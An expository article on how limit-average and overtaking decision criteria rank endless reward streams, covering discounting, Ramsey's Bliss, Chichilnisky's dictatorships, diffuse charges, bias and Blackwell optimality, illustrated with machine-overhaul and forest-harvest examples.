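# Limit-average and overtaking agents and their indifference to finite stretches of behavior

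## Comparing endless streams of reward

Limit-average and overtaking agents are two idealized decision makers in the theory of choice over time. Both face an endless future and give a reward the same weight whenever it comes. Most theories of choice over time instead give later rewards less weight, which economists call discounting. An agent that does not discount needs another way to compare plans whose rewards never stop. The limit-average agent compares the long-run average reward per period. The overtaking agent compares running totals and prefers the plan whose total is eventually ahead and stays ahead.

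A loss that lasts a thousand years and then ends has no effect on a long-run average. It does lower a running total, but any permanent improvement, however slight, eventually makes up for it. How agents with these two objectives treat the near term bears on whether they would be dangerous, whether anyone could judge them by their early behavior, and whether they would tolerate delays caused by humans.

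### States, actions and policies

The standard model of an agent that acts period after period is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each combination of state and action, and transition probabilities that depend only on the present state and action. In each period the agent observes the state, picks an action and receives the reward, and the system then moves to a new state. *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* (Jonsson, 2022) gives a manufacturing chain and a natural resource as examples.

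A workshop with one machine, which is either worn or sound, can be modeled as an MDP with two states. A worn machine earns 1 per period when it runs. The owner can instead spend a period overhauling it, which earns nothing and leaves it sound. A sound machine earns 2 per period and, for simplicity, never wears out again.

A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. "Always run the machine" is one, and "overhaul it if it is worn, otherwise run it" is another. Each policy produces a reward stream, an endless sequence of rewards, one per period. Starting from a worn machine, the first policy yields 1, 1, 1, … and the second yields 0, 2, 2, 2, …. Both policies are stationary, meaning that they depend only on the current state. A policy may also depend on the date, the history so far or the toss of a coin. For example, "run for ten periods, then overhaul" depends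 on the date and yields ten 1s, a single 0, and 2s from then on.

When rewards depend on chance, the stream lists expected rewards. Suppose an overhaul works only half the time and the owner keeps trying until it does. The expected rewards are then 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. As Jonsson points out, this assumes that the agent cares only about expected reward. A sure reward of 2 counts the same as an even gamble between 0 and 4, so the model cannot represent risk aversion.

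### Why simple addition fails

An agent can compare two streams of reward over a fixed number of periods by adding up each one and choosing the larger total. This method can fail when the streams never end. For example, the streams 1, 1, 1, … and 2, 2, 2, … have totals of $T$ and $2T$ after $T$ periods, and both totals grow without bound. If a stream's value is its total, both streams have infinite value, and the agent has no reason to prefer the second, even though it gives more reward in every period.

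Some streams have no total at all, not even an infinite one. The stream 1, −1, 1, −1, … has running totals 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which never settle. In the workshop example, both policies earn an infinite total, so the owner cannot decide whether to overhaul by comparing totals.

### Discounting

One remedy is to make later rewards count for less. Write $u = (u_1, u_2, u_3, \dots)$ for a reward stream and choose a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The discounted sum is

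$$D_\gamma(u) = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,t-1} u_t .$$

As long as the rewards stay within some fixed bounds, this sum is finite. With $\gamma = 0.9$:

- the stream 1, 1, 1, … is worth 10;
- the stream 2, 2, 2, … is worth 20.

With the same discount factor, the overhaul is worth 18 and running the worn machine is worth 10. With $\gamma = 0.4$, the overhaul is worth 1.33 and running is worth 1.67, so the owner never overhauls. The owner's preference switches at $\gamma = 0.5$.

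A discount factor can represent the risk that the process will end, rather than impatience. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) describe this interpretation in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*. In each period, something outside the agent's control ends the process with probability $1-\gamma$, and the expected total reward up to that point equals the discounted sum. An agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ therefore makes the same choices as one that gives every reward full weight but faces a 10% chance of termination each period.

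Discounting gives the far future almost no weight. *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers, 2014), a survey of the field, reproduces figures for a yearly discount factor of 0.9862, or a discount rate of 1.4 percent. At that rate, a dollar invested today must return about 4 dollars to be worthwhile if the payoff comes in a hundred years, and more than a million dollars if it comes in a thousand.

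In another example from Lauwers, several generations live modestly at a level of 0.1, the same number of generations then fell trees at full capacity and enjoy a level of 1, and everyone afterwards gets 0 because the forest is gone. The alternative is a sustainable harvest that gives every generation 0.25. With eight generations in each of the first two groups and $\gamma = 0.9$, felling the forest is worth about 3.02 and preserving it 2.5, so the discounting planner fells it.

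### The limit average

The second remedy divides the running total by the number of periods before letting that number grow. The value of a stream under the limit-average criterion is

$$g(u) = \liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t ,$$

and one stream is at least as good as another if its value is at least as high. Other names for the criterion are "average reward" and "limit of means". For the two constant streams:

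- the running average of 1, 1, 1, … is always 1, so its value is 1;
- the running average of 2, 2, 2, … is always 2, so its value is 2.

The symbol $\liminf$ stands for the lower limit, the lowest level that a sequence keeps returning to or approaching, however late one starts to watch. If the running average settles down, the lower limit is the number it settles on. But the average may never settle. For example, a stream might give a reward of 1 for one period, 0 for two, 1 for four, 0 for eight, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. Its running average swings forever between values near 2/3 and values near 1/3, and the lower limit assigns the stream the lower of the two, 1/3.

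Such streams are unusual, since in an MDP with finitely many states and actions, the running average of expected rewards converges for every stationary policy. The limit is the policy's gain, or long-run average reward. Jonsson instead takes the lower limit of the average difference between two streams, but the two versions of the criterion agree whenever the averages converge.

In the workshop, running the worn machine has a gain of 1. The overhaul stream 0, 2, 2, 2, … has a running average of 1 after two periods, 1.8 after ten and 1.98 after a hundred, approaching its gain of 2, so the owner should overhaul the machine. The ranking in the forest example also reverses, because the felling plan has a long-run average of 0 and the sustainable harvest has one of 0.25.

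### Overtaking

The third remedy gives up on attaching a number to each stream and compares streams in pairs. Under the overtaking criterion, $u$ is at least as good as $v$ if

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (u_t - v_t) \ \ge\ 0 .$$

The sum is the lead of $u$ over $v$ after $T$ periods. If the condition holds in one direction and fails in the other, $u$ is strictly better. For the examples so far:

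- the lead of 2, 2, 2, … over 1, 1, 1, … is 1, 2, 3, …, so the 2s win;
- the lead of 0, 2, 2, 2, … over 1, 1, 1, … is −1, 0, 1, 2, …, so the overhaul wins, and it is ahead from the third period on.

In the forest example the sustainable harvest pulls ahead of the felling plan in the thirty-sixth generation and stays there.

"Eventually ahead and stays ahead" is a good summary of the rule, but the formula is slightly more permissive. A stream whose lead alternates between 1 and 0 forever still counts as strictly better, because it is never behind and keeps regaining its lead.

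The criterion cannot compare some pairs of streams. In an example that Jonsson adapts from earlier work, one stream is 2, 0, 2, 0, … and the other is 1, 2, 0, 2, 0, …. The first stream's lead in total reward is 1, −1, 1, −1, …, so the criterion neither ranks one stream above the other nor treats them as equally good. Partly for this reason, an agent that does not discount may have no optimal policy, even in a very small MDP.

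The table sets the three rules side by side.

| Reward stream | Discounted sum ($\gamma = 0.9$) | Limit average | Place under overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 20 | 2 | first |
| 0, 2, 2, 2, … | 18 | 2 | second |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 10 | 1 | third |

The streams in the first two rows differ only in the first period. The limit average ranks them equally, while the overtaking criterion prefers the first because its total reward stays 2 higher forever.

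Lauwers and the economist William Zame proved that no explicitly definable ranking of reward streams can meet three demands at once: treating all periods alike, so that swapping the rewards of two periods makes no difference; registering an improvement in any single period; and comparing every pair of streams. Discounting does not treat all periods alike, the limit average ignores improvements in single periods, and overtaking leaves some pairs of streams unranked.

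### Where the undiscounted criteria came from

The refusal to discount began as a moral position. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save, assuming the nation lasts forever. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination, though he worked out the discounted case later in the paper. He may have felt differently in private. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) recall an earlier after-dinner talk in which Ramsey took a different view of the future, and endorse the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's suggestion that the talk expressed a personal discount rate and the paper a public one.

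Ramsey avoided the infinite total by adding up shortfalls instead of enjoyment. He assumed that there is a highest obtainable rate of enjoyment, which he named Bliss, and minimized the total amount by which enjoyment falls short of it. If Bliss in the workshop is 2 per period, the total shortfall is 2 for overhauling at once, 12 for overhauling after ten periods, and infinite for never overhauling.

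In Ramsey's illustration of the resulting policy, a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300, which he conceded was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

The method needs a Bliss level that some plan reaches, or approaches fast enough to keep the total shortfall finite. In the 1960s, growth theorists began comparing plans directly with one another instead of with Bliss. Swapan Dasgupta's encyclopedia article *Optimal Growth* traces this overtaking criterion to a 1965 paper by the economist Carl C. von Weizsäcker. Two years later, David Gale applied it to a model of a multi-sector economy and gave a general result on when optimal plans exist without discounting. According to Mitra (1992), in *On the Existence of a Stationary Optimal Stock for a Multi-sector Economy*, that result substantially changed how economists approached the allocation of resources over time.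 Brock (1968), in *On Existence of Weakly Maximal Programs in von Neumann Growth Models*, used Gale's model and stated the definition essentially as above, with each period's utility in place of reward.

The limit average has a more practical origin. Feinberg and Shwartz, in the *Introduction* to their handbook on MDPs, credit Ronald Howard's 1960 book with starting the systematic study of the subject. Howard examined average reward as a way around totals that may be infinite. The statistician David Blackwell took up the undiscounted problem in 1962. In an abstract reprinted by the online archive Celebratio Mathematica, he called it "substantially more difficult" than the discounted problem and proposed to treat it as the limiting case of discount factors that approach 1. Two refinements of the limit average came from that work. One is the Blackwell optimal policy, which is optimal for every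 discount factor close enough to 1. The other is the bias of a policy, which is the total by which its rewards exceed or fall short of its gain as it approaches its long-run pattern.

### Ideal agents and trained systems

In all of this work, the "agent" is an ideal optimizer that knows the states, probabilities and rewards. It picks a policy that its criterion ranks at least as high as every other, whenever such a policy exists. The agent need not be a machine or even an individual, since Jonsson notes that the rewards can represent payouts to a consumer who lives forever or the utilities of successive generations. A theorem about a limit-average agent is therefore about how the limit-average criterion ranks policies.

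In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns a policy from the rewards it receives, discounted reward was the most popular criterion when Dewanto and Gallagher surveyed the field, though interest in average reward was growing. Engineers use the criterion to score a system's behavior during training, but the finished system could pursue a different objective, or none, so the criterion doesn't establish whether the system resembles a limit-average or overtaking agent.

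## What limit-average agents ignore

A limit-average agent gives no weight to anything that happens only before some final date. It also ignores certain losses that go on forever.

### Finite-stretch indifference

A criterion has finite-stretch indifference if changing the rewards in finitely many periods never changes its ranking. To see that the limit average has this property, take a stream $v$, change its rewards in finitely many periods, and call the result $u$. Let $D$ be the sum of the changes.

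1. After the last changed period, the running totals of $u$ and $v$ differ by exactly $D$, so their running averages after $T$ periods differ by $D/T$.
2. $D$ is a fixed number, so $D/T$ approaches zero as $T$ grows.
3. Two running averages whose difference approaches zero have the same lower limit, so $g(u) = g(v)$, and $u$ takes the same place in the ranking as $v$.

The proof doesn't depend on the size of $D$. Suppose the owner of a sound machine, which earns 2 per period, also loses 1,000 in each of the first 1,000 periods. The total loss of a million lowers the running average by 1 after a million periods, by 0.001 after a billion and by 0.000001 after a trillion, so the limit is still 2.

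The proof assumes that the rewards after the stretch stay the same. If the owner permanently ruins the machine in the first period, infinitely many rewards change, and so does the average.

*Bias optimality*, a handbook chapter by Lewis and Puterman on choosing among policies with the same long-run average reward, gives a small example. An agent starts in a state with two actions. One gives a reward of 100 and the other gives a reward of 1, and both lead to a state that gives a reward of 1 in every period from then on. Both reward streams have a long-run average of 1, so a limit-average agent has no reason to take the 100. Lewis and Puterman think any rational decision maker would take it. They call the average "underselective", meaning that too many policies tie for best.

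They also describe a warehouse manager who wants the lowest long-run average cost. The best kind of rule is to wait until stock falls below some level $s$ and then order enough to bring it up to a level $S$. Several pairs of levels may achieve the same lowest average. The manager could also order in any way for any finite time, then switch to one of the best rules, and still achieve the lowest average cost.

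The proof above does not fully cover the warehouse example, because a late switch can shift the timing of every later order, so costs may differ in infinitely many periods. The average is still the same if the running totals stay within a fixed distance of each other, because a bounded difference divided by $T$ also approaches zero.

A more general form of Jonsson's pair of alternating streams works the same way. One stream is 2, 0, 2, 0, … and the other is $c$, 2, 0, 2, 0, …, where $c$ can be any number. The first stream's running total minus the second's alternates between $2-c$ and $-c$ forever, and both streams average 1. An agent that turns down the second stream when $c$ is one billion is therefore still optimal by the limit-average criterion.

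### Losses that never end

A limit-average agent ignores even a difference in running totals that grows without bound, as long as it grows slowly enough. Suppose an agent loses 1 in every period whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16, ...). Its total loss is infinite, but only about $\sqrt{T}$ of the first $T$ periods are squares, so its average loss over those periods is about $1/\sqrt{T}$, which approaches zero as $T$ grows.

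| Periods so far | Total loss | Average loss per period |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

A loss in every period can also disappear from the long-run average if it shrinks toward zero. The stream 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, … is worse than the constant stream 1, 1, 1, … by $1/t$ in every period $t$. The total shortfall, $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, is infinite, but it grows so slowly that it reaches only about 14.4 after a million periods. Both streams have a long-run average of 1, and a limit-average agent is indifferent between them.

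Losses lower the limit average only if their total keeps growing roughly in proportion to time. Losing 1 unit every thousand periods forever lowers it by 0.001. A limit-average agent would therefore rather lose a trillion units once than lose 1 unit every thousand periods forever, although the recurring loss takes a quadrillion periods to add up to a trillion.

In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, stationary policies cannot produce these unbounded losses without lowering the average. Jonsson uses the fact that a stationary policy's reward stream is the sum of a repeating pattern and a remainder with a finite total. If two such streams have the same average, the difference between their running totals stays bounded. A policy can therefore lose an infinite amount without lowering its average only if it depends on the date or the history. For example, the workshop owner could run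 a sound machine in every period except those whose number is a perfect square. That policy still has an average of 2, so it is optimal.

### Dictatorship of the future

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky treated this kind of indifference as unfairness between generations. In *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* (1996), she ranks streams in which each period is a generation and each reward is that generation's utility, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. She calls a criterion a "dictatorship of the future" if it is insensitive to the utilities of any finite number of generations.

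Under her formal definition, a criterion is a dictatorship of the future if, whenever it ranks stream $\alpha$ above stream $\beta$, it still does so after all utilities up to some sufficiently late generation are replaced. The replacements can be any utilities, chosen separately for each stream.

The long-run average passes this test because the replacement affects only finitely many generations. If the first million generations in the forest example instead get 0 under the sustainable plan and 1 under the felling plan, the averages are still 0.25 and 0, so the sustainable plan still ranks higher.

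Chichilnisky makes the same objection to ranking streams by the lower limit of the utilities, without averaging. For the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … that lower limit is 0, while the long-run average is 1/2. Changing the utilities of finitely many early generations doesn't change the lower limit, so this criterion is also a dictatorship of the future.

She makes the reverse charge against discounting, that it is a "dictatorship of the present". A criterion is one if, whenever it ranks $\alpha$ above $\beta$, there is some generation after which no change in utilities can alter that ranking. Discounting fits this definition because its weights have a finite sum. If $\alpha$ is worth more than $\beta$, then far enough into the future the remaining weights add up to less than a third of the difference. Since utilities lie between 0 and 1, changing all of them after that point cannot close the gap.

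With a discount factor of 0.9, the first twenty-six generations of the forest example determine the decision. Even if the sustainable plan gave every later generation the maximum of 1 while the felling plan continued to give them 0, the sustainable plan would be worth about 2.98 and the felling plan about 3.02, so the discounting planner would still fell the forest.

The dictatorship of the present (discounting) and the dictatorship of the future (the limit average) are less symmetrical than their names suggest. Under discounting, every generation has some weight, so an improvement for any one of them makes a stream strictly better. The point after which changes can no longer reverse the ranking of two streams depends on the pair, and it can be very late if their discounted values are close. Under the limit average, no single generation has any weight in any comparison.

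In *Sustainable development*, Chichilnisky (2010) describes the long-run average as "biased in favour of the future and against the present". She proposes adding a discounted sum to a term for the long run, so that both the present and the future count.

### Weights that are zero for every finite stretch

With a finite number $N$ of generations, each can be given an equal weight of $1/N$. Chichilnisky points out that this weight goes to zero as $N$ grows without bound. With infinitely many periods, any equal positive weight would give the stream 1, 1, 1, … an infinite total, as simple addition does. A criterion that weights all periods equally and gives this stream a finite value must therefore give each period a weight of zero.

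An agent can give every single period zero weight and still give positive weight to some sets of periods. *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations* (Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues, 2026) studies agents of this kind. It starts from a "charge", which gives each set of periods a weight between 0 and 1 and gives the set of all periods a weight of 1. A charge is finitely additive, meaning that if two sets have no period in common, the weight of their union is the sum of their weights. A charge is "diffuse" if every single period has weight zero.

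A diffuse charge gives each period weight zero, so every finite set of periods also has weight zero. The set of all periods still has weight 1, which is consistent because finite additivity covers only sums of finitely many weights.

An agent that uses a diffuse charge values a stream with only a few different rewards by multiplying each reward by the weight of the set of periods in which it arrives, then adding the results. A stream with many different rewards can be approximated by these simpler ones. A diffuse charge gives zero weight to every finite set of periods, so changing the rewards in such a set doesn't change the stream's value. Every agent that uses a diffuse charge therefore has finite-stretch indifference.

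The long-run average belongs to this family. It corresponds to a "frequency charge", whose weight for a set is the share of all periods that the set makes up in the long run, whenever that share settles down:

- the odd periods have weight 1/2;
- every thousandth period has weight 1/1,000 in total;
- the perfect squares have weight 0.

If an agent receives 1 in odd periods and 0 in even periods, the value is 1/2.

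A different diffuse charge could put all its weight on the periods numbered by perfect squares, and an agent with that charge would care only about those periods. Every agent with a diffuse charge ignores finite stretches, but limit-average agents also ignore rare periods because they weight periods by frequency.

Some charges leave an agent with no best policy. Flesch and colleagues give an example in which the agent chooses, in every odd period, whether to receive 1 now and 0 in the next period, or 0 now and 1 in the next. The charge spreads half its weight evenly over the odd periods. It puts the other half on the even periods, with all of that half falling on the multiples of 4, all of it on the multiples of 8, and so on for every higher power of 2.

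If the agent delays its reward once every four periods, so that a reward arrives at each multiple of 4, the policy is worth 3/4. Delaying once every eight periods is worth 7/8, and once every sixteen is worth 15/16. The agent can always do better by delaying more rarely, but never delaying is worth only 1/2, so no policy is optimal.

Charges avoid this problem if they give each set a weight between the lower and upper limits of its frequency. Flesch and colleagues cite a result by Abraham Neyman that in any MDP with finitely many states and actions, a single stationary policy is optimal for all such charges. Any stationary Blackwell optimal policy has this property.

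A frequency charge must assign a weight to every set, including sets whose frequency does not converge. *Extreme points of the set of density measures* (2014) shows that each such charge corresponds to exactly one additive extension of the long-run average to all bounded streams.

No one can write down such a rule explicitly. Lauwers (2010) proved in *Purely finitely additive measures are non-constructible objects* that the usual axioms of set theory, without the axiom of choice, do not imply that such weights exist. The axiom of choice lets mathematicians assume that infinitely many selections have been made without giving a rule for making them. *Range of density measures* (2013) cites a model of set theory, built by David Pincus and Robert Solovay, in which the axiom fails and no such weights exist.

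The lower-limit formula for the limit average is explicit, but the value it gives the sum of two streams can differ from the sum of their values. The earlier stream of 1s and 0s in blocks that double in length has a value of 1/3, and so does the stream made by swapping its 0s and 1s. The two streams add up to 1, 1, 1, …, which has a value of 1, not 2/3.

Chichilnisky lists the lower limit of utilities as a finitely additive measure, which, for the same reason, is not strictly correct. Her claim that the lower limit is a dictatorship of the future doesn't depend on this classification.

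### Criticism and defense

Jonsson calls indifference to finite stretches the standard criticism of average reward. He states an axiom that requires an agent to strictly prefer one stream to another if the first is at least as good in every period and better in some period. Average reward violates this axiom whenever the improvements are confined to a finite stretch.

*Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023), a paper on MDPs with uncertain transition probabilities, gives a medical example. Doctors planning a course of treatment care about long-term goals, typically that the patient survives to leave hospital, but also about the patient's condition throughout. Suppose two treatments give the same chance of survival and the same health afterwards, but one causes weeks of severe pain. In an endless model, both have the same long-run average, so the criterion gives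 the doctor no reason to choose the less painful one.

One defense of the average is that every alternative also has a drawback. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (Nakamura, 2025) starts from the economist Peter Diamond's 1965 result that no ranking of all streams can treat generations impartially, respond to every improvement and be continuous. Continuity means, roughly, that tiny changes in everyone's utility cannot reverse a strict preference.

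Nakamura argues that completeness and continuity may be essential in economic applications and gives up some sensitivity to improvements instead. The weaker requirement is that a stream must rank higher if every generation gains by at least some fixed amount. For streams whose running averages settle down, the limit average is the only complete and continuous ranking that meets this requirement and three others:

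- swapping the utilities of finitely many generations makes no difference;
- adding the same amount to one generation's utility in both streams leaves their ranking unchanged;
- if $u$ is at least as good as $v$ whenever both are cut off at a late enough date and then continue forever at their own average so far, $u$ is at least as good as $v$.

The last condition replaces a more common one, in which both streams continue with the same utilities after the cut. Two streams with the same continuation differ only in a finite stretch, so a limit-average agent always treats them as equally good. The common condition would therefore be useless for this agent, because it would make every stream as good as every other.

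Nakamura calls the change to the sensitivity requirement slight, and it is if the plans being compared differ by a lasting amount for everyone. But the change also allows a ranking to ignore any gain to the first million generations, and even a gain to every generation if the gain shrinks towards zero, as in the example with a shortfall of $1/t$.

A more practical defense of the limit average is that it requires no discount factor. Grand-Clément and colleagues note that in some applications, such as game-playing programs, the discount factor has no natural meaning and is used only to help the algorithm. A discount factor close to 1 can also slow the computation.

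Ignoring the beginning can also simplify the problem. In the workshop, the policy of overhauling a worn machine and running a sound one has a gain of 2 whichever condition the machine starts in, so an engineer can judge the policy's long-run performance without knowing that condition. This simplification is reasonable when the start-up phase is short and does little harm.

Whether a limit-average agent can safely ignore a finite stretch of low reward depends on how long the system will run. Suppose a workshop's worn machine earns 1 per period, and an overhaul earns nothing while it lasts but raises earnings to 2 per period afterwards. If the workshop operates for 10,000 periods and the overhaul takes one of them, the actual average is 1.9998, very close to the limit average of 2. If the overhaul takes 6,000 periods, the actual average is 0.8, and the owner would do better to keep running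 the worn machine. The limit average is 2 in both cases.

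## What overtaking agents still count

In *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, a textbook chapter on games that the same players repeat, Rasmusen (2005) writes, "Any finite interval of time is insignificant compared to eternity." This is true for limit-average agents but only partly true for overtaking agents, which disregard a finite loss if it brings a large enough endless advantage and otherwise count it in full.

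### Every period counts

If a stream $u$ matches $v$ except that its reward in one period is higher by $d > 0$, the lead of $u$ over $v$ is 0 before that period and $d$ from then on. The lower limit of the lead is therefore $d$, so $u$ is strictly better. If several periods improve and none gets worse, the lead never falls and ends up positive, so $u$ is again strictly better. Overtaking thus satisfies the monotonicity axiom that the limit average violates.

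Offered Lewis and Puterman's choice between 100 and 1 before an endless run of 1s, an overtaking agent takes the 100.

The same reasoning covers streams that differ forever, as long as the differences add up to a finite total. The lead then settles at some number $D$, and the sign of $D$ decides the ranking. *Repeated Games*, a set of lecture notes from Ohio State University, compares two short streams with a stream of zeros:

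- The stream −1, 2, 0, 0, … has $D = 1$, so an overtaking agent prefers it to the zeros. A discounting agent does so only if its discount factor is above 1/2.
- The stream 1, −1, 0, 0, … has $D = 0$, so an overtaking agent is indifferent. Every discounting agent prefers it to the zeros, because the gain comes before the loss.

A limit-average agent is indifferent in both cases. An overtaking agent cares how much reward arrives in total, but not when.

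An advantage that lasts forever may still not make up for a finite loss. Suppose an agent can give up 3 units of reward now to receive 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on in later periods. It gains in every later period, but the gains add up to only 2. The difference in total reward between accepting and declining approaches −1, so an overtaking agent declines.

### Why a higher average outweighs any finite loss

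The other half of Rasmusen's remark does hold for overtaking agents. Suppose the running averages of $u$ and $v$ converge, and the limit for $u$ is higher by $d$.

1. The lead of $u$ over $v$ after $T$ periods, divided by $T$, approaches $d$. From some date on, it is more than $d/2$.
2. From that date on, the lead itself is more than $dT/2$, which grows without bound.
3. Now subtract a total of $K$ from the early rewards of $u$. Once these losses are over, the lead is still more than $dT/2 - K$, which is positive for every $T$ above $2K/d$.

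An overtaking agent accepts any finite loss $K$, however small $d$ is.

The proof requires the running averages to converge. The stream of 1s and 0s in blocks that double in length has a limit-average value of 1/3, so the limit-average criterion ranks a constant stream of 0.4 above it. But the block stream's running average keeps returning to values near 2/3. Each stream's running total therefore passes the other's infinitely often, and overtaking does not rank them.

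The priority of the average is not peculiar to overtaking. Jonsson lists five axioms that overtaking satisfies. Besides monotonicity, they are:

- swapping the rewards of two periods makes no difference;
- adding the same stream to both sides leaves the ranking unchanged;
- putting the same extra reward in front of both streams leaves the ranking unchanged;
- if $u$ beats $v$ whenever both drop to zero after the same late enough date, then $u$ is at least as good as $v$.

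Any ranking that satisfies all five axioms places a stream with a higher long-run average above one with a lower average. The swapping and adding axioms imply that moving reward from one period to another doesn't affect the ranking, so two streams that are zero from some period on rank by their totals. If $u$ has a higher average than $v$, it has the higher total at every late enough cutoff, so it is at least as good as $v$. Subtracting a small enough constant from every reward of $u$ keeps its average above that of $v$, so the reduced stream is also at least as good as $v$. By monotonicity, $u$ is strictly better than the reduced stream, and therefore strictly better than $v$.

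Someone who finds this priority unacceptable must therefore reject one of the axioms. Discounting violates the swapping axiom.

### Gain first, then bias

For stationary policies in a finite MDP, a formula shows how much weight finite losses have. The total reward after $T$ periods is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t = gT + h + r_T ,$$

where $g$ is the policy's gain and $h$ is its bias. The remainder $r_T$ either fades to zero or keeps swinging around zero within fixed bounds.

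The formula holds because the reward stream of a stationary policy is the sum of a repeating pattern and a part with a finite total. Over the first $T$ steps, the repeating pattern contributes $gT$ plus an error that also repeats, and the other part contributes an amount that converges to its total. The bias is that total plus the average of the repeating error.

The workshop provides some examples. All of them start with a worn machine, which earns 1 per period, while a sound one earns 2.

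| Policy | Reward stream | Total after $T$ periods | Gain | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overhaul | 1, 1, 1, … | $T$ | 1 | 0 |
| Overhaul at once | 0, 2, 2, … | $2T - 2$ | 2 | −2 |
| Keep trying an overhaul that works half the time | 0, 1, 1.5, … | $2T - 4 + 4/2^T$ | 2 | −4 |
| Overhaul after ten periods | ten 1s, 0, 2, 2, … | $2T - 12$, from the eleventh period on | 2 | −12 |

The last policy is not stationary, because it depends on the date, but the formula still works for it. Its bias is also the negative of Ramsey's total shortfall, because Bliss in the workshop equals the gain of 2.

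Subtracting one total from another gives the lead of one policy over another:

$$(g - g')\,T + (h - h') + (r_T - r'_T).$$

If the gains differ, the first term eventually outgrows everything else. If the gains are equal, the lead stays near the difference in bias. An overtaking agent therefore ranks policies by gain and breaks ties by bias, though swings in the remainder can leave two policies unranked.

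Bias is useful only for comparing policies with the same gain, because it measures each policy against its own long-run average. For example, never overhauling has a higher bias than overhauling at once, but does worse from the third period on.

Dewanto and Gallagher explain that researchers often model a task that ends as an endless MDP by adding a final state that yields 0 forever. Every policy that reaches this state has a gain of 0, so a limit-average agent is indifferent between playing a game well and playing it badly. An overtaking agent breaks the tie by comparing bias, which for such a policy is its total reward. On a task that always ends, the agent therefore behaves like an ordinary maximizer of total reward.

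### Leads that keep swinging

Jonsson's pair of alternating streams shows what happens when the remainder does not fade:

- $u$ = 2, 0, 2, 0, …
- $v$ = $c$, 2, 0, 2, 0, …

$u$ and $v$ both have a gain of 1. The bias of $u$ is 1/2 and the bias of $v$ is $c - 1/2$, so the difference is $1 - c$. The lead of $u$ over $v$ alternates between $2 - c$ and $-c$, so it never settles at $1 - c$.

If $c$ is 0 or less, $u$'s running total never falls below $v$'s, so an overtaking agent chooses $u$. If $c$ is 2 or more, $v$'s total never falls below $u$'s, so the agent chooses $v$. If $c$ is between 0 and 2, which total is larger keeps changing, so overtaking doesn't rank $u$ and $v$.

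In that case, an overtaking agent's behavior depends on the definition of an optimal policy. Jonsson adopts a definition that requires a policy to be at least as good as every other, so no optimal policy exists. Economists who study growth often use a weaker definition, under which a policy is optimal if no other policy beats it, so both choices are optimal. Even so, an overtaking agent never turns down a $c$ of one billion, whereas a limit-average agent might.

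A refinement called average overtaking removes the gap. It averages the leads over time instead of looking at the lead itself:

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{s=1}^{t} (u_s - v_s) \ \ge\ 0 .$$

The inner sum is the lead after $t$ periods. In the example, the leads average out to $1 - c$.

| Criterion | $u$ is better | The streams tie | $v$ is better | No ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
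| Limit average | never | for every $c$ | never | never |
| Overtaking | $c \le 0$ | never | $c \ge 2$ | $0 < c < 2$ |
| Average overtaking | $c < 1$ | $c = 1$ | $c > 1$ | never |

When stationary policies have equal gains, averaging cancels the swings and leaves only the difference in bias. Average overtaking therefore always ranks stationary policies by gain, then by bias.

Averaging has a small drawback when streams can be arbitrary, because it can turn a strict ranking into a tie. Suppose $u$'s running total is 1 higher than $v$'s after each period whose number is a perfect square, and equal to it after every other period. Overtaking ranks $u$ strictly higher. But perfect squares become ever rarer, so the average lead approaches zero and the two streams tie under average overtaking.

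Jonsson supports the refinement with a "compensation principle". Suppose an agent must wait one period before its reward stream starts, and receives some reward in that period as compensation. According to the principle, the compensation that leaves the agent indifferent to the delay is the stream's long-run average. In the example, $v$ is $u$ delayed by one period with compensation $c$, and $u$ averages 1, so the agent is indifferent between $u$ and $v$ when $c = 1$.

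Average overtaking is the only ranking that satisfies the compensation principle, monotonicity, and the adding axiom on the reward streams of stationary policies. The limit average also satisfies the compensation principle, but only because any amount of compensation is enough under that ranking.

### Discount factors close to 1

Blackwell optimality also puts gain before bias. For a stationary policy in a finite MDP, Dewanto and Gallagher write the discounted sum as

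$$D_\gamma(u) = \frac{g}{1-\gamma} + h + e(\gamma),$$

where $e(\gamma)$ approaches zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Overhauling at once is worth exactly $2/(1-\gamma) - 2$, which is 18 for $\gamma = 0.9$, 198 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,998 for $\gamma = 0.999$. The gain term grows without bound while the bias stays at −2. A policy with a higher gain therefore wins once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, whatever its bias. In the workshop, any $\gamma$ above 0.5 is close enough.

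If gain and bias both tie, the term $e(\gamma)$ can still break the tie. The streams 2, 0, 0, … and 1, 1, 0, 0, … both have a gain of 0 and a bias of 2, and an overtaking agent is indifferent between them. Their discounted sums are 2 and $1 + \gamma$, so the first stream is better for every discount factor below 1 because its reward comes earlier. Dewanto and Gallagher give a three-state example in which two policies tie in the same way and only one of them is Blackwell optimal.

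Blackwell optimality thus slightly prefers earlier rewards, and it violates the swapping axiom. In Jonsson's example, it selects $u$ when $c = 1$, where average overtaking gives a tie. However, every finite MDP has a Blackwell optimal policy.

The discount factor above which a Blackwell optimal policy is optimal depends on the MDP. An agent with a fixed discount factor will accept only a limited finite loss for a given improvement in gain, while a Blackwell optimal agent will accept any finite loss.

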